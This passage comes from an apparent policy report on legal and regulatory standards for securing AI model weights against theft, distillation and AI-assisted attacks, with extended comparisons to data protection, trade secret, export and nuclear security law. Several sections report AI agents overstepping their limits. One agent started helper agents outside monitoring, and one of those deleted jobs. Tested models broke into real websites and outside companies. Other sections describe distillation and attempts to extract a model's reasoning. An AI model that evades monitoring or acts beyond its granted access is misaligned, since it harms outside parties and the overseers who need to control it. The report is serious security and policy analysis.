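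The same post describes a 2023 case in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that participants in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT in September 2026. There is no public evidence that any of these intruders copied a weights file.

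### Why a theft could go unnoticed

An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started helper agents outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the agents from the deletion, not from any alarm, according to a security blogger's review of the company's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A thief who copies a file would not leave this kind of sign, because the original stays in place.

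Anthropic found other problems in similarly indirect ways. An outside tip led it to the contractors' API key. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave models unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that the models broke into real websites three times. The company noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. For eleven months it also ran contractors' conversations without the filters that block dangerous biology content, and the setting that disabled the filters stopped the system from logging what they would have caught.

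The public knows about these lapses because Anthropic published them. A company that has disclosed fewer may have better security, or it may not have looked as hard. A company that discovers a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and RAND's national security experts believed the public never hears about most attacks by well-resourced states.

The lack of reported weight thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. If one theft in ten became public and three had taken place, the chance that all three stayed secret would be 0.9³, or about 73%. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it probably differs by attacker. Extortion gangs threaten to publish what they take, so the absence of a ransom demand is some evidence that no gang has the weights of a leading model. An intelligence service would want to use the model quietly, so its silence is no evidence that it hasn't stolen the weights.

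### How well OpenAI and Anthropic are protected

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level RAND designed to protect against criminal syndicates and insiders. Faisal attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3. If she is right, the story's claim that both companies can keep out criminal gangs is more generous than the rating, because a company below SL3 lacks something that RAND's experts thought necessary against those gangs.

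Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is fair, since a company keeps many of its defences confidential, but outsiders could just as easily have missed weaknesses. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, and Anthropic concedes the more important point about foreign states.

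Anthropic's August 2026 risk report stated that the company's protections cover cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use new chains of unknown software flaws, and said no leading developer could meet a standard that included them. The report lists ten security controls, including limits on outgoing bandwidth and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. In the public version, Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot use the list to check the SL3 rating.

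By August 2026, Anthropic's reason for leaving these attackers out was that nobody could yet stop them. Its earlier security standard, quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, gave a different reason. It excluded about ten groups with state-level resources, as well as state programmes that specifically target the company, on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

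The old reason would be hard to defend for Anthropic's newest models. A US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computer systems within hours, during tests with US intelligence agencies. The official cautioned that the model had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. Even so, a foreign state's hackers would have an obvious use for a model that can find such flaws.

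Better security would slow the companies down. Rosen recommends isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). She also wants the government to share classified threat assessments, which would help determine whom to defend against. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies should be required to do much more. Anthropic plans ambitious research into stopping the world's best-resourced attackers and aims to finish it by the time AI can greatly speed up AI research. thezvi doubts that this and the company's other planned measures will be enough.

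Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder, because it is renting computing power from more providers, whose security varies, and because attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. It also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes off easier ways of copying a model, such as cheap distillation.

### Distillation campaigns

Distillation has left a much fuller record than weight theft because every query passes through the victim's servers. In February 2026, Anthropic published its accusations about the 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI warned of industrial-scale distillation, and OpenAI described the campaign it had disrupted.

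| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

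The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges. They cover different periods, so a larger total does not necessarily mean a higher daily rate. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, more than three times Moonshot's daily average over three months.

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds. A programmer running a coding agent could easily send as many, so a limit on each account would either fail to stop the copying or annoy paying customers. Banning accounts did not stop the campaign either, because Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group of accounts when Anthropic banned the first.

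Anthropic attributes the campaigns to these companies with high confidence, but it competes with them and outsiders cannot inspect its records. The totals also overstate how much went into training. Moonshot, for example, forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as output from its Kimi model. Anthropic found that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but part of the traffic was closer to unauthorised resale than to distillation.

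A distiller can succeed with far fewer than 151 million exchanges. Anthropic's August report counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement in areas such as coding, hacking or biology. A transcript may contain several exchanges. Even if only one in a hundred of Alibaba's exchanges was useful, it would still have 1.5 million useful exchanges.

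Anthropic tested its countermeasures by training models on transcripts of the kind a distiller would collect. The countermeasures clearly reduced how much the models improved at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic called the countermeasures "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get around them. One company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the company then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

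Strong protection on one model can also lead attackers to switch to another. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected customers can use.

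These campaigns help show who attacks AI companies. The accused are large commercial firms, and they used false identities on a scale that no amateur would attempt. Even if courts find distillation lawful, an assessor applying the EDPB's draft guidelines could cite the campaigns to show that people have already evaded a prohibition in a comparable situation.

### What a break-in costs with AI agents

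AI agents can now do some of the work that attackers used to need skilled staff for. The UK AI Security Institute measured how much in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). A cyber range is a simulated network where testers practise attacks. This one imitated a company with hardened defences, and its designers had not planted a way in.

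Both OpenAI models compromised the network in every run they completed, without human help, and did original security research to do it. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. At that price, the amateur attacker RAND describes, who has $1,000, could pay for five attempts. Yet in 2024 RAND's experts gave this attacker at most a 20% chance of finding and using an unknown software flaw.

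The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a company at SL3 should have staff and software watching for intruders. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access at the start than intended, and the institute did not ask them to steal a weights file past bandwidth limits and two-person approval. The result means that a shortage of skilled people no longer holds back an attacker who has an unrestricted model of this quality, but it doesn't mean that somebody can steal GPT-6.2 Astra for $168.

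Such an attacker may not have to wait long. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the institute's small, weakly defended test network. By July, Kimi K3 had also completed an attack of this kind. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 openly, and anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards.

Criminals already use AI in real break-ins. Anthropic's September report describes a political activist with stolen API keys, several people after money and a state spy, who each ran campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic judged that these campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. In one case, suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen login credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took more than a terabyte of data from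 a technology provider. RAND put the weights of a leading model at terabytes, so this theft was on nearly the same scale as stealing a model's weights.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, and nobody can rerun them without AI to see how long they would have taken. But the attackers used its ordinary Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its strongest ones. The state spy, whom Anthropic links to a known Russian espionage group, targeted more than 20 organisations and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. AI has therefore helped strong attackers as well as weak ones, and if a developer raises its defences by one level, the state it was worried about may have improved too.

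In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. According to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the letter blamed AI, which some of the signatories sell, for making sophisticated attacks cheaper and more accessible.

Agents have also broken into companies when nobody wanted them to. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. A few days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had breached three companies, Reuters reported. Between 25 and 28 July, shortly before that disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute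 ran one exercise 122 times with several models, deliberately giving them internet access. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them.

These incidents complicate any legal test based on whether a person is likely to break the law. The testers had a lawful purpose and gave no order to attack outsiders. A law-abiding user with a capable agent could likewise break into a system that neither the user nor the system's owner expected the agent to touch.

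### Weaknesses in cryptography

The US export rules rely on encryption to stop every attacker who lacks the key. AI models have found weaknesses in several cryptographic methods, including one that experts had studied for years.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. HAWK was designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack, which effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, which is ten times the budget RAND assumes for a lone professional and a tenth of the budget it assumes for a criminal syndicate.

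Halving a key's strength in bits cuts the work of guessing it by far more than half. A machine that needed ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key could try every 64-bit key in less than 20 seconds. Nobody had put HAWK into use. Forging a signature would not by itself open an encrypted weights file, but it might help an attacker pass off malicious software as a genuine update.

The findings announced in December concern cryptography in actual use. On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, Faisal reports. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged organisations to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December,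 the two developers said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer US post-quantum standards were unaffected. Both brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027.

Mehta says the companies have developed software that can break certain encryption standards, a claim that goes further than their joint statement. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods, so other developers cannot tell from the statement whether their own encrypted weights are at risk. Because the remedy is post-quantum cryptography, the problem may lie mainly in how computers agree on keys and check identities over a network. If so, an attacker would have a better chance of reading a recorded transfer of weights between data centres than a stolen encrypted disk.

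The discoveries also make the models that produced them more valuable to steal. In RAND's classification, only OC5, the class for state operations of 1,000 people, has knowledge years ahead of the public. A thief who stole one of these unreleased models might be able to rediscover the weaknesses with a far smaller team. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information, hoping to read it later. They could do the same with an encrypted weights file, although the model might be obsolete by the time they decrypted it.

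## Whether the legal standards can set security levels for closed weights

A rule requiring developers to protect closed weights has to specify which attackers the protection must stop. RAND's classes give a scale for comparing the attackers that data protection, trade secret and export control law assume, because RAND states the people, time and money available to each class.

The table below applies five legal tests to the seven questions about an attacker. Each cell gives the legal answer, followed by the RAND class that fits it best, or "none" if the answer does not indicate a class. The matches are this report's own inference. No court or regulator has made them, and a lawyer could reasonably assign several entries a higher or lower class.

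| Question | GDPR identifiability test | UK motivated intruder | Trade secret precautions | Export rules on recipients | Export encryption provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Cost counts, but no figure: none | Free public resources: OC1 | No figure: none | No figure: none | Any amount: OC5 |
| Time | Time counts, but no figure: none | No figure: none | No figure: none | No figure: none | Any amount: OC5 |
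| Skill | Depends on who is likely to try: OC1 to OC5 | Reasonably competent, higher for valuable data: OC1 to OC3 | Enough for methods that owners can anticipate: OC2 | Not considered: none | Cannot break approved encryption: OC4 |
| Starting access | Recipients, rogue employees, sometimes outsiders: OC3 | Public information, sometimes a rogue employee: OC1 to OC3 | Employees, suppliers and visitors: OC3 | Whatever the exporter sends: none | The encrypted file without the key: OC4 |
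| Hired help | Yes, if easy to find: OC2 | May advertise for information: OC1 | Not settled: none | Not considered: none | Yes, but no helper has the key: OC5 |
| Obeys the law | Yes, unless evidence suggests otherwise: none, then up to OC5 | Usually, but may commit crimes for valuable data: up to OC3 | No: any class | May be a hostile state: OC4 or OC5 | No: any class |
| Looking ahead | Foreseeable developments, no period: none | The same: none | Methods known at the time: none | Not considered: none | The current approved standard: none |

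Only the encryption provision fully accounts for an attacker's money and time, because no amount of either would let someone guess a 128-bit key. It is weaker against an attacker's skill, since an OC5 attacker might secretly know how to break an approved cipher. The provision also does not protect weights while the model is running.

The GDPR test is the hardest to predict. An assessor who leaves out foreign intelligence agencies will arrive at about OC3, and one who includes them will arrive at OC5. If the developer then adopted RAND's matching security level, it would need two independent layers of security in the first case and eight in the second.

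Under trade secret law, owners are expected to plan for dishonest employees and for outsiders who use familiar methods. These attackers are OC3 at most. Since OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below SL3, a court would probably accept the precautions they already take. The export rules on recipients come closest to naming the hostile states that worry security experts, but they do not require anyone to keep those states out. The GDPR's separate security duty, Article 32, is not in the table because it does not describe an attacker.

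The last row has no matches, partly because RAND's classes have no date. A rule that named OC3 would still have to specify whether it meant the criminal syndicate of 2024 or the same syndicate with AI agents.

### Whose losses count

A court might not need a description of the attacker if it could work out the right level of security from costs and benefits, as Judge Posner proposed for Rockwell's drawings. On that approach a precaution is worth requiring if

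*C* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

where *C* is its yearly cost, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the yearly chances of theft without and with it, and *L* is the loss from a theft.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft of the weights would cost the developer $500 million and other people $20 billion. An upgrade costing $200 million a year would cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 2%.

| | Developer's loss only | Everyone's losses |
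|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $500 million | $20.5 billion |
| Expected yearly loss without the upgrade | $50 million | $2.05 billion |
| Expected yearly loss with the upgrade | $10 million | $410 million |
| Yearly saving | $40 million | $1.64 billion |
| Yearly cost of the upgrade | $200 million | $200 million |
| Required? | No | Yes |

If the court counts only the developer's loss, the upgrade costs five times what it saves. A more effective upgrade would still cost more than it saved, because preventing every theft would save the developer only $50 million a year. If the court counts everyone's losses, the upgrade saves about eight times its cost. This second result does not depend on a precise estimate, because the saving would still equal the cost if the harm to other people were only a tenth as large, at $2 billion.

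Trade secret law uses the first column because the owner is the one asking the court for help. An owner who skips a sensible precaution may lose the right to sue, and normally nobody else suffers from that choice. But in the example, about 98% of the loss falls on people outside the company. A legislator could use Posner's calculation for model weights, but would have to add these outside losses, which Posner had no reason to count. A ruling that precautions were reasonable for a trade secret is poor evidence that they are enough to protect the public.

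Nobody has reliable figures for a real model. RAND's experts gave broad ranges for individual steps towards stealing the weights, but did not estimate the yearly chance of theft. The harm to other people depends on who the thief is, and is smaller if anyone can already download an equally dangerous model. The burden of extra security is also uncertain, because it should include the research that security slows down. A regulator could still use the calculation to find out which uncertainties would change the decision.

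### The case for borrowing, and the objections

Existing law has already dealt with disputes that a new rule would have to settle from scratch. The EDPB, for example, has worked out in draft how to treat an attacker who hires a specialist and when to expect someone to break the law. A reasonableness standard also keeps the burden proportionate, since a small model that could do little harm needs less protection than a leading one. Its wording can stay the same while the required defences change with technology.

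The legal standards are most useful for judging whether an attacker would hire help or commit crimes. They are much less useful for estimating the attacker's money and time, where the table is mostly blank, and a developer has to know those resources to decide between SL3 and SL4.

The most basic objection is that lawmakers wrote these standards for other purposes. A legislator can partly meet it by borrowing the factors and changing the harm they are meant to prevent, but would have to drop some parts. For example, the GDPR's starting assumption that people obey the law makes sense for a company receiving a dataset from a business partner, but not for someone who breaks in to take a weights file.

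Timing is also a problem, because a court judges precautions after the theft, when it knows which defence failed and the weights are already gone. Hindsight may make a sensible developer look careless. Sachdev quotes a guide for federal judges which warns that jurors cannot be expected to know what risks most businesses face or how they could reduce them. The CJEU's ruling in the Bulgarian case gives developers some protection, since a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the court still rules after the theft, and only an inspection beforehand can protect the public.

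Vague wording makes early inspection harder, because an inspector and a developer may disagree, each plausibly, about what is "reasonable". The factors that Sachdev lists from the trade secret literature include the size and character of the business. This is fair to small firms when the secret is an ordinary one, but it could let a startup protect a dangerous model less well than a large company would have to protect the same file. Regulators can reduce the vagueness with guidance, much as US drug regulations turned "effective controls" into set times that a safe must resist burglary, but the figures would then come from the regulator rather than the borrowed law.

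None of the three bodies of law clearly obliges a private company to withstand a foreign state. Restraint makes sense because a company has no army or intelligence service, and a duty that nobody can meet does not improve security. But lawmakers have mostly not addressed the question for model weights, let alone decided to excuse developers, so each developer decides for itself how capable an attacker to defend against.

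### The tugs without radios

The remaining objection is that reasonableness can become circular. Judges often decide what is reasonable by looking at what others in the industry do. If every AI developer has weak security, each can defend itself by pointing to the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic have already written comparisons with other developers into their safety frameworks.

The classic answer comes from the American judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*. In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather around midnight. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost the last of its three barges off the New Jersey coast, although the crews survived. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of stronger winds the evening before the gale, but neither tug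 received it because the only radios on board were the masters' own and were not working.

Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner of these two could argue that it had followed normal practice. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but held that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that courts must ultimately decide what is required. The court found the tugs unseaworthy without working radios and held their owner liable. It also held the barges' owner liable to the cargo owners, because the barges leaked and their pumps failed.

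This case resembles the theft of model weights more closely than the trade secret cases do, because the plaintiffs lost property through someone else's carelessness. It also suggests a way to limit hindsight. Four other tows had taken shelter at the breakwater that day after a milder forecast, and Hand treated their masters as impartial experts who had made the decision under the same conditions. A court could similarly ask what the most careful AI developer was doing before the theft, given the warnings that everyone had. If one developer had adopted a defence, that would then count against those that had not.

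The ruling has limits as a precedent. There was no settled custom on radios, so Hand did not have to condemn a whole industry, although he wrote that courts could. A suitable radio was also cheap and fairly reliable. A court could easily extend this reasoning to require that two people approve access to the weights. Holding every developer negligent for not reaching SL4, which is expensive and includes measures that some experts think do not work, would be much bolder.

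Courts are also slow. Hand gave his judgment in July 1932, more than four years after the barges sank. ChatGPT has been available for only about four years, so a ruling that took as long would concern defences against attackers very different from those developers faced by the time it arrived.

### A threat fixed by the regulator

A regulator can avoid both the circle and the delay by describing the attacker in advance. The United States does this for nuclear sites with a "design basis threat". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines the term as a description of the type, composition and capabilities of the adversary that a security system must protect against. Design basis threats have been in the regulations since 1979, according to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. Reactor owners must be able to defend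 against sabotage, and owners of the most sensitive fuel plants must also be able to prevent theft.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) revised its description of attackers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The attackers it describes are willing to kill or be killed. They may arrive in several groups through several entrances, with help from an insider, and may use a vehicle bomb on land or water. The Commission added cyberattack after public comments. Restricted documents give the number of attackers and their exact weapons. The Commission can update these documents after its regular threat reviews without rewriting the regulation, provided the changes stay within the regulation's terms.

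The Commission's staff analysed hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the few very large ones, to choose the size of the attacking force. They also studied terrorists' training manuals and attacks on guarded sites, and consulted law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The result still depended on judgement. Some commenters wanted at least 19 attackers, the number on 11 September. The Commission replied that one official report described four separate hijackings, while the FBI counted a single act by four teams.

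The design basis threat is the largest adversary that a private security force can "reasonably be expected to defend" against, not the worst attack anyone can imagine. This standard also depends on what is reasonable, but a regulator with access to intelligence decides that once for the whole industry, before an attack. Posner's approach makes cost part of the standard, whereas the Commission maintains that it may not legally consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate, though it may when choosing how owners should provide it.

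The nuclear rules also explicitly address foreign states. A 1967 regulation, adopted amid fears that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, excuses reactor owners from defending against enemies of the United States. However, the design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, not their nationality or sponsor. If private guards gain better defences, the Commission can require them to stop a stronger force, whoever sent it. A standard based on attackers' capabilities would suit model weights better than a list of forbidden countries, because a criminal gang and a state agency may use the same software flaw.

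Private companies cannot defend against some threats on their own. About 820 of the 919 comments on the nuclear rule called for steel barriers or something similar to stop aircraft. The Commission rejected the barriers because it thought the measures it had already ordered to limit the damage from an aircraft strike were sufficient. It left active defence, such as anti-aircraft missiles, to the government because that requires military weapons. A regulator could treat OC5 attacks on model weights in the same way, with the government sharing intelligence and the developer limiting the damage. Limiting the damage would be harder than at a reactor, where operators can cool the fuel and fight the fire, because a developer cannot recall stolen weights.

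The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also considers how attractive a target is to thieves. It relaxed several requirements for a South Carolina plant testing fuel that contained plutonium, because each assembly was over 12 feet long, weighed about 1,500 pounds and was less than 6% plutonium by weight. A weights file is also hard to steal partly because of its size, but a thief can compress it. A regulator that relaxed requirements for large files would have to check regularly whether their size still made them hard to steal.

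The obvious drawback of this approach is secrecy. Commenters complained that they could not comment intelligently on the proposal because the Commission had shown restricted details to industry but not to them. Similar secrecy would let an AI regulator use what intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers, but outsiders could not tell whether the regulator had chosen its assumed attacker for convenience.

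A regulator can also weaken protection without changing the attacker it assumes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would keep the design basis threat but replace many detailed requirements with general performance criteria. It would abolish the minimum of ten armed responders and cut tactical drills from four a year to two. Guards would have to take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year. "High assurance" would become "reasonable assurance", which the Commission decided in 2016 means the same thing. The Commission estimates that the full proposal, which also changes drug testing and other matters, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years.

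Ho K. Nieh, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argued in its *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies. The Union of Concerned Scientists replied in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that plant owners could now dramatically weaken their defences, and that the aim was to save them money. Nieh's argument is convincing for some changes, such as dropping a fixed lighting level now that sensors can detect intruders in the dark. It is less convincing for the drills, because better technology doesn't show whether guards can still stop an attack. An AI rule would need to protect the testing schedule as firmly as the description of the attacker.

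Under the proposal, an owner could earn an exemption from most of the physical security rules by showing that the specified attacker could not cause a dangerous release of radiation, even with no guards or operators to intervene. This exemption is worth copying for AI models. A developer could earn one by showing that a thief could do little harm with the model, even after fine-tuning it. The regulator would have to repeat the test as fine-tuning methods improved.

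### Grading the attack

Evaluators using the Common Criteria (2022), an international method for evaluating the security of IT products, score the difficulty of an attack and do not have to predict who will carry it out. They use "attack potential", the points system that ENISA applies to tamper-resistant devices. ENISA's method for whole sectors also uses attack potential to select levels of security and assurance.

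For model weights, evaluators could try to steal a dummy file from the developer's real systems and score the easiest route they found. The regulator would require a higher score for a more dangerous model. This would replace a dispute about what is reasonable with a test that another team could repeat. Because scores fall as attacks become common knowledge, a developer could not rely on an old certificate.

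A tamper-resistant device changes little after certification, whereas an AI company constantly changes its software, suppliers and staff. Evaluators also cannot realistically test whether an employee would accept a bribe or give in to threats against their family, so certification would cover technical attacks better than attacks through employees.

AI agents create a further problem because the ratings are based on expertise and time being scarce. If evaluators scored GPT-6.2 Astra's break-in by the human expertise it would once have required, they would overrate the test network's security. They would do better to measure what the attack requires when using the best agents an attacker could plausibly obtain, and to repeat the measurement whenever a much stronger model appears.

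An attack rating measures how hard a theft would be, but somebody must still decide how hard is enough. That depends on the harm a theft could do and on who is likely to try. Attack ratings are therefore better suited to checking whether a developer can stop a specified attacker than to choosing that attacker.

### How specific the rule should be

Legislators must also decide how much detail to put into a security rule. A principle might require "appropriate security", while a detailed rule might require two people to approve every copy of the weights. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, treat these as ends of a spectrum. They propose four questions for deciding how specific a requirement should be at most:

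- How well do people understand the risks?
- Is it clear which behaviour would reduce them?
- How important is legal certainty?
- Do the companies' incentives match the aim of the regulation?

Schuett and colleagues place security controls, including those for weights, around the middle. Controls are complicated and depend on how a company implements them, and in 2024 experts were unsure which AI-specific attacks would work. But RAND had written fairly detailed guidelines, probably because national security specialists already knew a lot about protecting secrets. Schuett and colleagues would have regulators and standards bodies draw on those specialists when filling in the details.

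For AI regulation as a whole, they recommend starting mostly with principles, supervising companies closely and building up the regulator's expertise, then adding more detailed rules over time. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. They accept that more rules might be better from the start if these or their other assumptions are wrong.

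Their questions now lead to different conclusions. Since 2024, the SL5 Task Force has published draft specifications that make it clearer what strong protection would involve. When outsiders bear most of the loss from a theft, as in the invented example, the developer's incentives also match the public interest poorly. Both are reasons for more detailed requirements or closer supervision. But attackers' abilities have changed greatly within months, which is a reason not to fix a list of controls for years.

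A legislator can handle this by making some parts of the rule more specific than others. Schuett and colleagues observe that legislation usually takes longest to change, and that voluntary standards can also be slow when many parties must agree. The statute could therefore state only the borrowed principle, which requires security proportionate to the harm a theft could do to anyone, against attackers who may hire help and break the law. A regulator would specify the attacker's people, money, starting access and AI tools, and update that specification at least once a year. Developers could choose their own controls, provided those controls passed realistic tests against that attacker.

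Supervision matters as much as wording. Trade secret law is flexible, but nobody checks the owner's precautions until there is a lawsuit. Data protection authorities can inspect a company earlier, but they look for risks to the people whose data it holds. If a legislature copied the word "reasonable" into an AI statute without giving a regulator the power to specify the attacker and test the defences, a developer at SL3 could plausibly claim to comply even if the most likely thief were a foreign state.

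## Whether the legal standards can decide when weights may be released

A regulator can demand better security for closed weights whenever attackers improve. Security requirements cannot protect weights after an open release, so the developer has to consider future attackers before publishing. The three bodies of law treat publication differently.

### What each law would do about a release

Trade secret law leaves the decision to the owner, who may end the protection at any time by publishing the weights. Someone else could object only if the weights contained their own secret, for instance because the developer had improperly distilled a rival's model. A court would then be protecting the rival's business, regardless of the model's danger to the public.

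Export controls also generally stop applying at publication, because published technology is exempt. When BIS added model weights to the control list in January 2025, it covered only certain closed models. The agency judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. It made this judgement about open models in general, so no developer had to show that it was true of a particular model.

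Officials could change their minds, but a licence for a named recipient does not suit a file that anyone can copy. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would probably let some copies through, and favours deciding how to release each model according to its risk. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks such controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The supply of advanced chips is an obvious one, but developers can't use a rule about chips to decide whether to publish a model's weights.

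Data protection law becomes stricter when a developer publishes a model's weights. Under paragraph 89 of the EDPB's draft guidelines, anybody may be able to access publicly available data, so the possible attackers include everyone. If that makes the model personal data, the developer needs a legal basis for publishing it. Brännvall and colleagues think the simplified approach, which ignores differences between the parties' resources, is the natural choice for anything a developer publishes.

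Of the three, only the data protection test resembles a release test. An assessor can apply it before publication, considering everyone who might obtain the file, and must account for foreseeable technology. But the test covers only what the model reveals about people, not the harm the model could help someone do.

### A release test for dangerous abilities

A legislator could keep the structure of the GDPR test and replace identification with some other harm. The assessor would first describe that harm precisely enough for testers to try to cause it, for example "someone with no hacking experience uses the model to break into a mid-sized company's network" rather than "misuse". NTIA's *Recommendations*, from its 2024 report on open models, proposes that the government keep a list of such risk cases, each with indicators to watch, thresholds and possible responses. A developer would have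 to assess several cases, since a model may be harmless in biology but dangerous in hacking.

The next step is to identify the attackers, who include everyone who can download the file and anyone they could hire. The assessor should concentrate on the most capable people who might plausibly try, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and share the modified model. A licence that forbids misuse would matter little, because the EDPB gives contractual promises limited weight and NTIA's *Background* notes that such restrictions can be hard to enforce.

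The assessor then estimates what these attackers would have to spend to cause the harm, including fine-tuning, data, computing and anything they need besides the model, such as laboratory equipment. Removing refusals costs very little, while adding an ability the model lacks may require expensive data. For hacking, the main expense may be running the model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model produced working attacks on the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. RAND's lone professional, with $10,000, could afford about ten. The cost of such an attack would not be "disproportionate" for an ordinary criminal.

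Finally, the assessor checks whether the likelihood of the harm is low enough to count as insignificant. The GDPR sets no numerical threshold, so a regulator would have to choose one for each harm. The regulator could do this by limiting the expected damage, which is the likelihood of the harm multiplied by its size. A harm a thousand times worse than another would then have to be a thousand times less likely before the developer could publish the weights.

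### Where the analogy strains

Privacy law does not scale its threshold in this way. The EDPB distinguishes the value of data to an attacker from their sensitivity, and notes that a person's hobby may be harmless to reveal but valuable to advertisers. Data about a hobby and data about a diagnosis can therefore be equally identifiable. A test for dangerous abilities, however, would have to treat an epidemic differently from a stolen password.

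The contextual approach also examines each party separately, which could badly mislead an assessor about the risk of mass harm. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a published model and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Each attempt looks insignificant, but if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The assessor therefore has to combine the risk from everyone who might try.

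In other respects the privacy test would be too strict, because an assessor who looked only at the model's answers would overestimate the danger. An attacker who gets the right information has identified the person, but someone who wants to start an epidemic still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, and suppliers or the police may stop them. NTIA suggests that restricting physical materials may be the better response when a model helps people make dangerous objects.

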